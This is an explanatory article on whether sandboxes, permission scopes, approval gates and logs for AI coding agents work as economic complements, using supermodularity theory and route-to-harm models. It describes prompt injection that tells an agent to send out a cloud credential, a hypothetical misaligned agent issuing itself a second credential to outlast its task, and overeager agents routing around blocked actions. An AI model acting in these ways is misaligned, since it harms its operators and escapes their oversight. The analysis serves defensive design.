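# Are AI safety controls complements? What adopting only some of them achieves

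## The four controls and the claim about them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account, over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that distinguishes an agent from a model answering a single prompt. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model turns its text into commands and feeds the results back in. One request can lead to dozens of actions, and all of them can take effect without anyone checking them first.

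Organisations that run agents therefore put controls on them. In computer security, a control is any safeguard that limits, checks or records what a system does. Four kinds come up often for agents: sandboxes, permission scopes, approval gates and logs. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which draws on authorised attempts to break into such systems, recommends sandboxing, access control, logging, and cleaning inputs and outputs for every deployment. But in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Hu (2026) found that among 70 public agent projects, some isolation was common but thorough audit was rare.

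A company that adopts two of the four controls may get a reasonable share of the protection that all four would give. It may get much less if the controls are what economists call complements, meaning that each one adds more protection when the others are in place.

### A coding agent and three sources of harm

Suppose a small software company uses a coding agent. The agent can change the code in the company's repository, has a credential for the cloud account where the website and customer database run, and has an email address to which customers send bug reports. A customer emails that the export button no longer works, and an engineer asks the agent to fix it.

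The most obvious danger is that the agent makes an honest mistake. It might need a database to test its repair on, mistake the live one for a copy and empty it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, distinguishes such misjudgements from overeager behaviour, though the difference matters little to a company that has lost its database. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would have approved, for example by using a password it came across.

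In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent carries them out as if they came from its user. The bug report could end with an instruction to send the cloud credential to an outside address. Both the engineer's request and the customer's email reach the model as text, and models do not always tell the two apart. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on one benchmark of such attacks, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time, but attackers who had 100 tries and could adapt succeeded 5 or 6 percent of the time. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* ranks injection as the primary threat to coding agents and says it can arrive through sources such as malicious repositories, proposed code changes, configuration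 files and responses from outside tools. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, worries about injection more than about accidental damage.

The agent may also pursue an aim that its operator never set. Researchers call this misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. For example, the coding agent might issue itself a second cloud credential so that it could keep running after the engineer closed the task.

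A control that works well against one of these dangers may do little against another. An attacker looks for gaps in a control, and a misaligned agent might, but an agent that makes a mistake does not. This distinction is not sharp, however. Anthropic reports that more capable models err less often but are also better at finding ways to reach a goal that no written rule forbids. Any estimate of a control's value therefore applies to a particular mix of dangers.

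### What each control does

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks an agent's code can reach. It acts on the agent's surroundings and is always in force. For the coding agent, it could be a virtual machine that holds a copy of the repository and can connect only to the cloud provider and the mail server. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits, because a check inside the agent's own software covers the first command but not the programs that command starts.

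A sandbox does not stop anything the agent does inside it, so the agent can still ruin its copy of the code. It also does not distinguish good uses of an open channel from bad ones, so an agent that can reach the mail server can mail out the credential. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that sandboxing works only if every relevant effect passes through the sandbox. NVIDIA warns that in many products the sandbox covers shell commands, while file editors, extensions and other helpers run outside it.

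A permission scope is the set of tools, credentials and actions that an agent has authority to use. The company sets the scope before the task begins, and it is enforced mainly by the services the agent logs in to, such as a cloud provider or mail server, which check every request against it. Most of these services are outside any sandbox. Coding agents often run with all of their user's permissions. NVIDIA advises companies to start with no credentials or a minimal set and add what the task needs, ideally as tokens that soon expire. A coding agent could then hold a credential that lets it read error reports and update a test site, and the provider would refuse any request to delete the customer database. But a scope does not control how the agent uses the permissions it has. An agent with permission to answer customers can send them nonsense, or send one customer's data to another.

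These two controls overlap. A list of permitted websites could count as either, and Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency*, which catalogues controls for agents, has a single entry for "tool allowlists and sandbox". This overlap makes it harder to compare companies by the number of controls they have.

An approval gate is a point at which the agent must stop until a person or a policy check allows its next action. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a manual page for the coding agent Codex, explains that the sandbox sets the technical boundaries and the approval policy determines when the agent has to ask before crossing them. At the software company, the engineer might have to confirm every email to an outside address and every change to the live site. The check can also be automatic. On several subscription plans, Anthropic's coding agent now submits its actions by default to a classifier,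 a model that allows or blocks them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

A gate is only as reliable as the person or classifier deciding what to let through. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted about 93 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove inattention, since most of the requests may have deserved approval, but Anthropic also says that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The classifier let through 17 percent of the 52 real overeager actions on which Anthropic tested it. A gate also cannot stop an action that never reaches it, or one that looks harmless by itself and does damage only in combination with later actions.

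Logging means recording an agent's actions for live or later review. A log does not stop an action by itself, but it is useful when somebody reads it and then revokes a credential, restores a database or tightens a rule. Live review could in principle interrupt the agent, but *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* found that systems seldom blocked an action before it happened, to avoid hindering the agent's performance.

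Ordinary security logs show that a process started or a file changed, but not why. OpenAI's (2026) account of how it runs Codex in-house describes logs that also include the user's request, the approval decisions and each tool's results, so that security staff can reconstruct why the agent acted. But even a full log can make an attack look harmless. Anthropic points out that after a poisoned document steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only an authorised request that succeeded. Reid and colleagues class logging as a foundational control, one that other controls depend on. The argument about complements starts from this kind of dependence.

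### Two claims that are easy to run together

People who insist that a company needs all four controls may mean either of two things. The first is that the controls are complements, which means that their joint value exceeds the sum of their stand-alone values. Economists study this relation as supermodularity. A control's stand-alone value is the reduction in expected loss it brings when none of the others is present. The second claim is that a partial set yields little compared with the full one, which does not follow from the first claim even though it sounds as if it does.

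The first claim is plausible because a sandbox may help the approval gate catch more than it would alone. According to OpenAI, sandboxing reduces approval fatigue by letting routine commands run without approval. The engineer then gets fewer requests and can look at each one properly. This doesn't show whether the gate was nearly worthless without the sandbox.

Two controls can be complements even when one of them alone achieves a lot, as some invented figures show. Suppose that running the coding agent for a year without controls would cost the company $100,000 in expected losses. A sandbox alone would save $40,000 of this, an approval gate alone would save $30,000, and the two together would save $80,000. They are complements because together they save $10,000 more than the sum of what each saves alone. But a company that buys only the sandbox still gets half the savings of the pair. If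 the sandbox alone saved only $3,000 and the gate alone only $2,000, with the joint saving still $80,000, the controls would again be complements, but a company that bought just one would get almost nothing for its money.

The second claim can also hold without the first in a weaker sense. If the pair saves only $5,000 in that last case, either control alone does little for the company, and a company that already has one gains little by adding the second.

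"Partial" is also ambiguous, because fourteen different sets contain at least one of the four controls but not all of them. Three controls might give nearly the whole benefit where two give hardly any. So the claim that "a partial set yields little" may be true of the coding agent for some of these sets and false for others.

### The case for layers

Security engineers have long worked from a different idea, called layered protection or defence in depth. A company puts several safeguards between a danger and the thing it could damage, so that if one fails, another may hold. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices with holes in different places. Bengio and colleagues compare it with preventing infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect but can together cut the risk substantially. A vaccine is still worth having without a mask. By the same reasoning,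 the software company should set up its sandbox today, even if proper logs have to wait until next year.

There are good reasons for this view. Each control seems able to stop something on its own. For example, a narrow credential protects the customer database from an honest mistake even if nobody keeps a log. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, gives each control a separate function. Scopes and sandboxes limit the damage, human approval catches what gets past the other defences, and logs let the operators learn.

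How much protection extra layers add depends on how independently they fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai are writing about methods for making models themselves safe, but the same arithmetic applies to sandboxes and gates. Where real layers fall between these extremes is seldom known. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth".

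Layers of defence against the same danger also tend to be substitutes, meaning they are worth less together than the sum of what each is worth alone, because the second layer can stop only what the first let through. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) treats sandboxes and network limits as a backstop for when monitoring fails, and a backstop is worth most where the defence in front of it is weak or missing. When Anthropic advises that defences should "overlap and complement each other", it uses "complement" in the everyday sense. In the economist's sense, overlap tends to make defences substitutes.

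So the defender of layers rejects the second claim, since each layer helps by itself. The first claim is more open, because adding layers helps further whether they are substitutes or complements.

### What would count as evidence

Deciding between these views requires observing outcomes with each control alone and in combination. Testing a sandbox and an approval gate this way takes four versions of the coding agent: one with neither control, one with only the sandbox, one with only the gate and one with both, all facing the same tasks and kinds of danger. Experimenters call this a factorial test. The versions with a single control show how much each achieves alone. The controls are complements if the two together achieve more than the sum of these separate effects, and one control alone yields little if each separate effect is tiny compared with the combined one. All four controls would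 require sixteen versions, which helps to explain why such tests are rare.

A fair test records how much work the agent gets done as well as how much damage it does, because an agent that can do nothing does no damage. Bengio and colleagues note that sandboxing limits a system's ability to accomplish certain tasks directly. The attacks also have to change with the controls. An injected instruction written for an unguarded agent isn't designed to get past a gate, so a test that reused it everywhere would make the gate look more effective than it is.

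Much of what developers publish is about narrower questions than whether controls are complements. The 17 percent miss rate of Anthropic's classifier measures how an approval gate performs by itself. In the same post, Anthropic argues that the classifier and a separate filter for injected text are much harder to get past together than either would be alone. There is good reason to believe this, since the classifier never sees the text that misled the agent. But this is a weaker property than complementarity, because adding almost any second barrier makes a system harder to get past, even if it mostly duplicates the first.

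Adoption figures alone don't show whether two controls make each other more useful. Companies might keep buying both together for that reason, or simply because they have larger security budgets.

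## The economics of complements

Economists developed the modern theory of complements to explain how firms organise production. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, modelled the shift from mass production to flexible factories that make many products and respond quickly to the market. Their method works even for all-or-nothing choices, so it suits safety controls such as approval gates, which a company often either has or does not have.

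A later essay, *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994), applies the theory to large Japanese companies. These firms hired permanent staff almost only at entry level, so an employee who lost a job in mid-career was unlikely to find a comparable one. A promise of permanent employment removed much of that risk, which made the hiring policy more workable. Companies elsewhere often copied one Japanese practice at a time and gained little from it, and Milgrom and Roberts think this was because the supporting practices were missing. People who say a sandbox is useless without the other controls are making much the same argument. However, the essay interprets Japanese practice and does not test the theory on data.

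### Increasing differences

Write v(S) for the expected loss that a set of controls S saves, compared with having no controls, so that v(none) = 0. Two controls A and B have increasing differences if A saves at least as much when B is present as when B is absent:

v(A and B) − v(B) ≥ v(A) − v(none)

Since v(none) is zero, this amounts to v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B). When the left side is strictly larger, A and B are complements, and the gap between the two sides is their interaction effect. The gap is the same whichever control comes first. If a sandbox makes an approval gate worth $10,000 more, the gate also makes the sandbox worth $10,000 more, even if the sandbox's only effect on the gate is to spare the engineer some approval requests.

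For more than two controls, the general condition is that the value function is supermodular. For any two sets x and y,

f(x∨y) + f(x∧y) ≥ f(x) + f(y)

Here x∨y, the "join", contains every control in x or y, and x∧y, the "meet", contains only the controls in both. If x is a sandbox and a log, and y is a gate and a log, then the join is all three controls and the meet is the log. Rearranged, the inequality requires that adding the gate to a sandbox and a log saves at least as much as adding it to a log alone.

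Milgrom and Roberts point out that supermodularity can be tested by checking the controls two at a time, holding the rest fixed. Sandboxes, permission scopes, gates and logs form six pairs, and for each pair the other two controls can be on or off in four combinations. The value function is supermodular only if all 24 resulting inequalities hold.

A set of controls can be worth more than the sum of its parts even if some of them are substitutes, so this condition is much easier to meet than complementarity between every pair. Suppose a sandbox alone saves 30, a permission scope alone saves 30, and the two together save 40, because they block many of the same actions. A log alone saves nothing, but adding it raises the savings from either of the other controls to 50 and from the pair to 90, which is more than the 60 that the three save separately. The sandbox and the scope are still substitutes,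 with or without the log, because each adds less when the other is present.

Treating a control as either on or off also hides differences between versions of it. Milgrom and Roberts warn that reducing a choice to two options can leave out alternatives that would overturn the analysis. For example, a gate that stops every shell command and one that stops only outgoing email are both approval gates, but a sandbox may make the first much more useful without improving the second.

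### How a company gets stuck without controls

Suppose that A and B save 10 each alone and 60 together, and that each costs 20.

| Controls | Loss saved | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| B only | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Both | 60 | 40 | +20 |

A company with neither control would lose 10 by adding just one, but gain 20 by adding both. If it tries controls one at a time and keeps only those that pay for themselves, it will try one, drop it and stay where it started. It will conclude, correctly, that the control was not worth the money without the other one.

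Having no controls is a local optimum here, meaning that no single change improves on it, even though having both controls would be better. Having both is another local optimum, since dropping either would turn a gain of 20 into a loss of 10. Two companies with the same agents and dangers could therefore end up with different controls, one with both and the other with none, depending only on where they began. Milgrom and Roberts use this to explain why reforms fail when managers introduce them piece by piece. Results may get worse until the last piece is in place, and managers may give up before then. Splitting the decision between departments has a similar effect, because neither department can justify its own control unless it can count on the other to adopt one too. A rule that forced the company to adopt A would make B worth buying, since B would then save 50 for a cost of 20.

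Now suppose that A and B save 40 each alone and 90 together, at the same cost.

| Controls | Loss saved | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| B only | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| Both | 90 | 40 | +50 |

These controls are also complements, with an interaction effect of 10, but a company that adds one control at a time, whenever doing so brings a net gain, will end up with both. The first brings a net gain of 20 and the second a further 30.

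A company can be stuck adopting neither of two controls only if each costs more than it saves alone, while the pair costs less than it saves together. The pair must then save more than the two controls' separate savings combined, so controls that trap a company in this way are always complements. But complements don't always create a trap. If the controls save 10 each alone and 60 together, the trap exists at any price between 10 and 30 per control. If they save 40 each alone and 90 together, it exists only between 40 and 45. To tell whether a company could be trapped, one therefore needs to know the size of the interaction effect and the cost of the controls, as well as whether they are complements.

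Complementarity also affects how much protection a whole industry gets from a given number of controls. Suppose again that the controls save 10 each alone and 60 together, and that 50 of 100 companies have A and 50 have B. If the same 50 companies have both, the average saving is 30 per company. If companies adopt A and B independently, about 25 have both, 25 have only A, 25 have only B and 25 have neither, and the average saving is 20. The industry spends the same amount either way. Milgrom and Roberts prove a general version of this for supermodular functions, showing that random departures from a plan do less harm on average when they all go in the same direction.

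### When one control becomes cheaper

Subtracting costs does not change whether controls are complements, as long as adopting one does not change the cost of the other. If one engineer can run both a sandbox and a log for little more than the cost of running either alone, the saving is itself a reason to adopt them together.

Topkis (1978), in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*, gave general conditions under which the best choice rises with some feature of the situation. A submodular function is one for which the supermodular inequality runs the other way, and minimising one is the same problem as maximising a supermodular one. For controls, Topkis's theorem implies that when one control becomes cheaper, the best level of every complement stays the same or rises. (If several sets are tied for best, this holds for a suitable choice among them.)

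In the earlier example, controls A and B each save 10 alone and save 60 together. If each costs 35, the pair costs 70, so the company should buy neither. If A's price then falls to 20, the pair costs 55 and brings a net gain of 5, while A alone still loses 10. The company should now buy both, even though B's price has not changed and B alone would still lose 25.

The theorem holds because a lower price for A can only strengthen the case for having A, and once A is in place, each of its complements saves at least as much as before and costs the same. The company therefore has no reason to drop any complements and may have reason to add some. Those additions raise the value of A and of each other. Milgrom and Roberts describe this as a multiplier, because the total change is larger than it would be if the company could adjust only one control.

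The theorem requires that choosing more of one control never forces a company to choose less of another. A fixed security budget breaks this condition. If the company can afford a sandbox or a gate but not both, a cheaper sandbox may lead it to buy the sandbox instead of the gate, even though the two are complements. The theorem also describes the best set of controls, which a company may never find if it tests controls one at a time.

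### Savings in money and savings in percent

Whether two controls count as complements can depend on whether their benefits are measured in absolute or proportional terms. Suppose that the expected loss from an agent is 100 a year, and that a sandbox and an approval gate each halve the remaining risk. Either alone saves 50, but together they save 75, which is 25 less than the sum of their separate savings. They are therefore substitutes in absolute terms but independent in proportional terms, because each halves the remaining risk whether or not the other is there.

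The same two controls can be complements on one scale and substitutes on the other. If together they left only 10 of the original 100, the second would remove 80 percent of the risk remaining after the first, compared with 50 percent on its own, so they would be complements in percentage terms. But they would save 90 together, less than the 100 from adding their separate savings, so they would be substitutes in absolute terms.

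The effect reverses when the quantity that multiplies is something good. The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula for output, multiplies powers of the inputs, as in xᵃyᵇ. Milgrom and Roberts give it as an example of a supermodular function when the exponents have the same sign. Its logarithm is a·log x + b·log y, a sum in which the inputs do not interact.

A company deciding which controls to buy should measure each one by the absolute reduction in expected loss, which it can compare with the control's cost. Suppose the gate costs 30. Without a sandbox it saves 50 and is worth buying, but behind a sandbox it saves only 25 and is not. The gate halves the risk in both cases, so the percentage reduction doesn't help the company decide. Absolute savings also predict how the company should respond to prices. If the sandbox costs 60, the best choice is the gate alone, with a net gain of 20.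 If the price of the sandbox falls to 10, the sandbox alone yields a net gain of 40 and the two together yield 35, so the company should buy the sandbox and drop the gate. If the two controls were complements, a lower sandbox price would not lead the company to drop the gate unless something like a fixed budget kept it from buying both.

Expected loss in money can leave things out. An incident that could bankrupt a company should count for more than its average cost, and some of the harm may fall on customers or strangers. Companies can correct for this by including both in the loss before comparing controls. Percentages are still useful for describing how controls work and for applying an estimate from one company to another with a different starting risk.

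On the absolute scale, two controls that each remove more than half of a risk cannot be complements, because together they would have to remove more than all of it. More generally, the reductions in risk that two complements achieve alone must add up to less than the whole risk. So the more evidence there is that a sandbox works well alone, the less likely it is to be a complement of any other control that also works well alone.

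Companies seldom know the interaction effect, so they have to guess it. *Misperceiving Interactions Among Complements and Substitutes*, a formal analysis of such errors, suggests that they are more costly when the activities are complements. The invented figures above can illustrate the error for both complements and substitutes. If two controls save 10 each alone and 60 together, and cost 40 in total, a company that simply added up the separate savings would expect to save only 20. It would buy neither and forgo a net gain of 20. If a sandbox and a gate each halve the risk and cost 30 each, the same company would expect the second control to save another 50. It would save only 25, leaving the company 5 worse off than with one control.

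### The steel finishing lines

The best-known evidence that a practice can have no effect when adopted alone comes from the steel industry. In *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1995) found that on one kind of production line, a coherent system of new practices for managing workers raised productivity substantially, while "adopting individual work practice innovations in isolation has no effect on productivity".

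*Old Dogs and New Tricks* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 1995) describes the data in more detail, which came from 36 finishing lines. These lines unroll coils of steel, weld them end to end, treat the long sheet and roll it up again. The researchers visited the lines and interviewed managers, operators and union representatives. Because the lines all did the same job with similar machines, differences in output were less likely to come from differences in product or technology. The researchers also adjusted for the age of each line, the quality of the incoming steel, maintenance and details of the equipment.

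The outcome was uptime, the share of a line's scheduled hours in which it ran. The data covered 2,190 monthly observations, about five years per line, and uptime averaged 91.9 percent. The practices included incentive pay, careful hiring, problem-solving teams, job security, job rotation, training and regular information sharing. There are good reasons to expect these practices to be complements. Workers often know how to make a line run better but may keep quiet if they fear they will lose their jobs as a result, so problem-solving teams should work better when workers are also promised job security.

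The researchers sorted the lines into four groups, from those with none of the main practices to those with all of them. Shaw (2004), in *The Human Resources Revolution*, gives later estimates from the same study for productivity, in percent. Both sets of estimates compare the other groups with the group that had none of the practices.

| Practices on the line | Gain in uptime, percentage points (Ichniowski and Shaw) | Gain in productivity, percent (Shaw) |
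|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and limited teamwork | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Most practices, usually with regular training and wide participation in teams | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| All practices | 6.2 | 6.7 |

Ichniowski and Shaw conservatively estimated that moving from none of the practices to all of them was worth about $173,000 a month per production line.

These figures show that adopting part of the system was worthwhile on these lines, even though single practices had no effect. Lines with only information sharing and limited teamwork got between a fifth and two-fifths of the full gain, depending on the estimate, and lines with most of the practices got roughly half or a little more.

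There is also less evidence on isolated practices than on bundles, because few lines used just one of the main practices. In January 1992 every line had either none of them or at least two, although some lines in the lowest group had one or two other practices from a longer list of 26.

The estimate of 6.2 points for the full system has a different weakness. No line switched into the full system during the study, so the estimate comes entirely from comparing different lines. Ichniowski and Shaw acknowledge that such comparisons could overstate the gain if the lines with the newest practices were better suited to them in ways the data did not capture. For the two partial systems, the researchers could also compare the same line, with the same workers and machines, before and after it changed its practices, and the gains held up at 2.5 and 3.5 points.

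Only 11 percent of the lines had the full system in 1992, which is odd if it worked so well. One explanation Ichniowski and Shaw consider is that lines were stuck at a local optimum, where changing one or two practices brought no improvement. They also consider a simpler one, that workers and supervisors used to the old practices found new ones hard to learn and resisted them. The pattern of adoption fits both explanations. New plants were much more likely to have the new practices, and old plants tended to change when they faced closure, often under new managers.

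*The Extroverted Firm* (Tambe, Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 2011), a study of firms' use of information technology, examined three organisational practices in 253 firms. Firms with only one or two of the practices were not measurably more productive than firms with none. If AI controls behaved like these practices, adopting only some of them would also bring no measurable benefit, as the strong claim predicts.

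### How often researchers find complements

By 2012 the theory was established enough to have its own chapter in *The Handbook of Organizational Economics*, Brynjolfsson and Milgrom's *Complementarity in Organizations*. Ennen and Richter's *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2009) gives some evidence of how common the effects are. It reviewed 73 empirical studies from two decades. In 43 of them, all the interactions examined were complementary. Another 24 had mixed results, and six found no complementarity or found that the elements undermined each other.

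The results depended heavily on the method. Of the 44 studies that tested pairs or triples of elements, 19 found complements throughout, 20 found them for some combinations but not others, and five found none. Of the 29 studies that compared whole systems, 24 were entirely positive. The contrast is sharpest for workplace practices like those on the steel lines. Three studies each tested between four and ten pairs of such practices, and each found only one pair of complements. Three studies of whole systems, including the steel study, covered many of the same practices and all reported complements.

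Ennen and Richter conclude that complementarity belongs to whole systems, so a study of two practices can miss it because a third was absent. The invented log, which is useless alone but raises the value of everything else, shows how this could happen. But studies of whole systems may also find complementarity more often because their method makes positive results easier to get. Suppose three practices each add two points to productivity and do not affect one another. Firms with all three will be six points ahead of firms with none, and a study that compares only those two groups cannot distinguish this from complementarity. Some studies of whole systems, such as the steel study, make finer comparisons. Ennen and Richter's explanation is also hard to refute, since any failure to find complements can be attributed to some element that nobody measured.

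These findings can't be used to estimate how often AI controls are complements. Ennen and Richter counted studies rather than estimating the size of the effects, because the studies differed too much in data and method to combine. Researchers choose to study practices they expect to be complements, and journals may prefer papers that find them. Ennen and Richter asked colleagues for unpublished work to reduce this problem and received six papers. They found no experiments. Almost every study compared different organisations that had chosen their own practices.

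In the review, complements tended to be unlike things, such as a company's knowledge and its strategy, while investing again in something similar often brought diminishing returns. In one study, skill in research and expertise in patent law were substitutes. If this pattern carries over to AI agents, a sandbox and a permission scope, which both limit what the agent can reach, are less likely to be complements than an approval gate and a log.

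## How the routes to harm decide whether controls are complements

A route to harm is a sequence of steps by which an error, an attack or a misbehaving agent causes damage. At the software company, the coding agent could leak the cloud credential in an email, or over a network connection opened from the shell. Two controls on the same route tend to be substitutes, because they stop many of the same events. Controls on different routes stop different events, and if an attacker can choose between the routes, each control may be worthless without the other. A company that knows its routes to harm can therefore often work out whether two controls are complements before it has any incident data.

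Let L be the expected yearly loss without controls. Controls A and B stop shares a and b of the harmful events on the routes they guard. In the examples, L is $1 million and each control stops 80 percent of those events unless stated otherwise.

### Two barriers on one route

Suppose that every leak would go out by email. The company installs a filter that searches outgoing messages for secrets, and an engineer then has to approve whatever the filter lets through. The filter stops a share a of the leaks. If the engineer is as likely to catch a leak that the filter missed as any other, she stops a share b of the remaining 1 − a. Together they save

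L(a + b − ab)

Each control saves $800,000 alone, but the pair saves only $960,000, which is less than the sum of their separate savings, so the two are substitutes. The second control adds $160,000 and is still worth buying if it costs less than that. It removes 80 percent of the remaining loss, the same proportion as the first.

Barriers like these would be substitutes even if they did not fail independently. Adding up the harm each barrier prevents on its own double-counts every leak that both would have stopped, so the pair can never prevent more than that sum. They prevent the full sum only if they never catch the same leak. For two barriers to be complements, one has to make the other work better, or the pair has to change what an attacker does. A sandbox does the first if it cuts the number of approval requests and the engineer then reads the rest more carefully.

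### Failures with a common cause

The formula for two barriers assumes that a leak which gets past the filter is no harder for the engineer to spot than any other. This is rarely true. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the correction, using the example of two intrusion detectors:

chance that both miss = (chance that A misses) × (chance that B misses) + covariance

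The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. This can happen even if the detectors run on separate machines and don't influence each other, because some attacks are harder for both to detect.

For example, suppose half of all leaks are easy to spot, and the filter and the engineer each stop all of them. The other half are hard to spot, and each stops only 60 percent. Each still stops 80 percent of all leaks. But together they miss 16 percent of the hard leaks (0.4 × 0.4), which is 8 percent of all leaks, twice the 4 percent they would miss if their failures were independent across all leaks. The pair now saves $920,000 instead of $960,000.

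Positive covariance between the failures of two barriers makes them closer substitutes. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some experiments with several versions of a program, deliberately made different to avoid shared faults, the covariance was far larger than the product of the versions' failure probabilities. Systems that combined such versions were still much more reliable on average than a single version, so correlated failures are not a reason to omit a second layer, though they reduce the benefit to expect from it.

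*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured such overlap for automatic approval gates. The test set had 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a gate should have blocked. One gate was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Gates | Share missed by each | Joint share missed, if independent | Joint share missed, observed |
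|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

These figures count an action as caught if the gate referred it to a person. Adding a second judge cut the misses by half, while adding the rules cut them by almost nine tenths, even though the rules were less accurate alone. Improving a gate can also be wasted effort. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set missed fewer actions, but any three of the judges combined would already have stopped all the newly caught ones. Judges from different companies were not clearly more independent than judges from the same company.

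Similar failures appear when models write software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than expected if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have in that case.

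Two gates may miss the same actions because they share a blind spot or because those actions are hard for any gate to judge, and it is often unclear which. Yang attributes between 32 and 62 percent of the judges' excess joint failures to difficulty, depending on the method, and concludes that the data are not enough to determine the share.

A common cause can also lie in the organisation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to model a coding agent inside a typical AI developer. In the model, one set of policies determines the agent's sandbox, the rules for reviewing its code and the thresholds for alerts. Under pressure to work faster, staff may grant exceptions to the sandbox, delete alerts that have never caught anything and leave the review rules unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each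 decision looks reasonable, but all the controls get weaker at once. The researchers had no operational data to show whether this happens in practice.

One remedy is to make each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others, which Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity. Dung and Mai similarly argue that, in research on making models safe, a less reliable technique often deserves priority over a more reliable one if its failures have less in common with those of existing techniques.

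### Barriers on two routes

Now suppose that half of the losses come through email and half through network connections. Control A guards email and control B guards the network. If the losses come from random faults, A saves La/2, B saves Lb/2, and together they save

L(a + b)/2

The interaction effect is zero because each barrier saves $400,000 with or without the other, and the pair saves $800,000. This is a reasonable model of honest mistakes. If a filter blocks an email, an agent that pasted a password into it by accident will not try to send the password over the network instead.

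An attacker might do exactly that. Suppose that an attack would succeed equally often by either route without controls, and that the attacker can see which route is more open and switch at no cost. The barriers let through 1 − a of the attacks by email and 1 − b by network, and the attacker picks whichever is larger. The controls therefore save

L · min(a, b)

where min(a, b) is the smaller of the two shares. If the company guards only email, b is zero and so is the saving, because every attack moves to the network. Both barriers together save $800,000, all of which is interaction effect.

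An overeager agent falls between these cases. When a control blocks one way of finishing a task, the agent may look for another, so it can behave like an adaptive attacker even though nobody is attacking.

The result that one barrier alone is worthless depends on the routes being equally good for the attacker. Suppose that, without controls, network attacks succeed half as often as email attacks, so the attacker starts with email. Guarding email alone pushes the attacker onto the worse route and saves $500,000, guarding the network alone saves nothing, and guarding both saves $800,000. The barriers are still complements, with an interaction effect of $300,000, but a company that guards email first gets more than half the benefit of guarding both from that barrier alone.

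Economists call the version with equally good routes a weakest-link problem. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which builds on Jack Hirshleifer's work from 1983, illustrates it with a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. Varian contrasts this with two other cases. In "total effort", protection depends on the sum of everyone's work, much as savings add up when faults are random. In "best shot", the city has several walls and only the highest matters. Two barriers on one route are a best-shot case if the weaker one stops nothing that the stronger one would miss.

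Varian studies what happens when different people are responsible for different parts of the wall. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by building higher than their neighbour. If the email team does nothing, the network team has no reason to do anything either. The city or company can settle at any level of matched effort from none up to a maximum, which depends on whoever has the least to gain relative to their costs. When costs differ, adding contributors makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because it is more likely that one of them has high costs.

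More routes also widen the gap between what an incomplete set of controls saves against accidents and what it saves against attacks. Suppose there are ten equally good routes and the company puts an 80 percent barrier on nine of them. If random faults are spread evenly over the routes, the nine barriers save $720,000, or 90 percent of what all ten would save, but they save nothing against an attacker who can find the tenth route.

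Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, studies a related problem in which a defender and an attacker both invest in AI and the attacker can strike at many points. The attacker's investment also makes the deployed defences less effective, so the share of attacks that a barrier stops can change, whereas the calculations above treat it as fixed. If signs of an attack at one point do not help the defender anywhere else, the protection at each point falls towards zero as the number of points grows. If every warning is useful everywhere, the number of points does not affect the balance between attack and defence. This suggests that shared warnings can complement separate barriers, though Bono derives the result from a model and does not test it on incidents.

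Some attackers give up when an attack is no longer worthwhile. In Varian's model, if protection is cheap enough relative to what the defender stands to lose, the defender does just enough to keep the attacker away. Deterrence can make even two barriers on one route complements. Suppose each barrier stops 40 percent of the attacks that reach it, and an attacker gives up if fewer than 40 percent would succeed. With one barrier, 60 percent succeed, so the attacks continue and the barrier saves $400,000. With both, only 36 percent would succeed, so the attacker gives up and the pair saves the full $1 million, $200,000 more than the sum of what each saves alone.

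### Detection and response

A barrier stops harm by itself, but a detector only helps if somebody acts on what it finds. Suppose that detection notices a share d of harmful events, and that a response prevents the loss in a share r of the events it notices. Their joint value is

L · d · r

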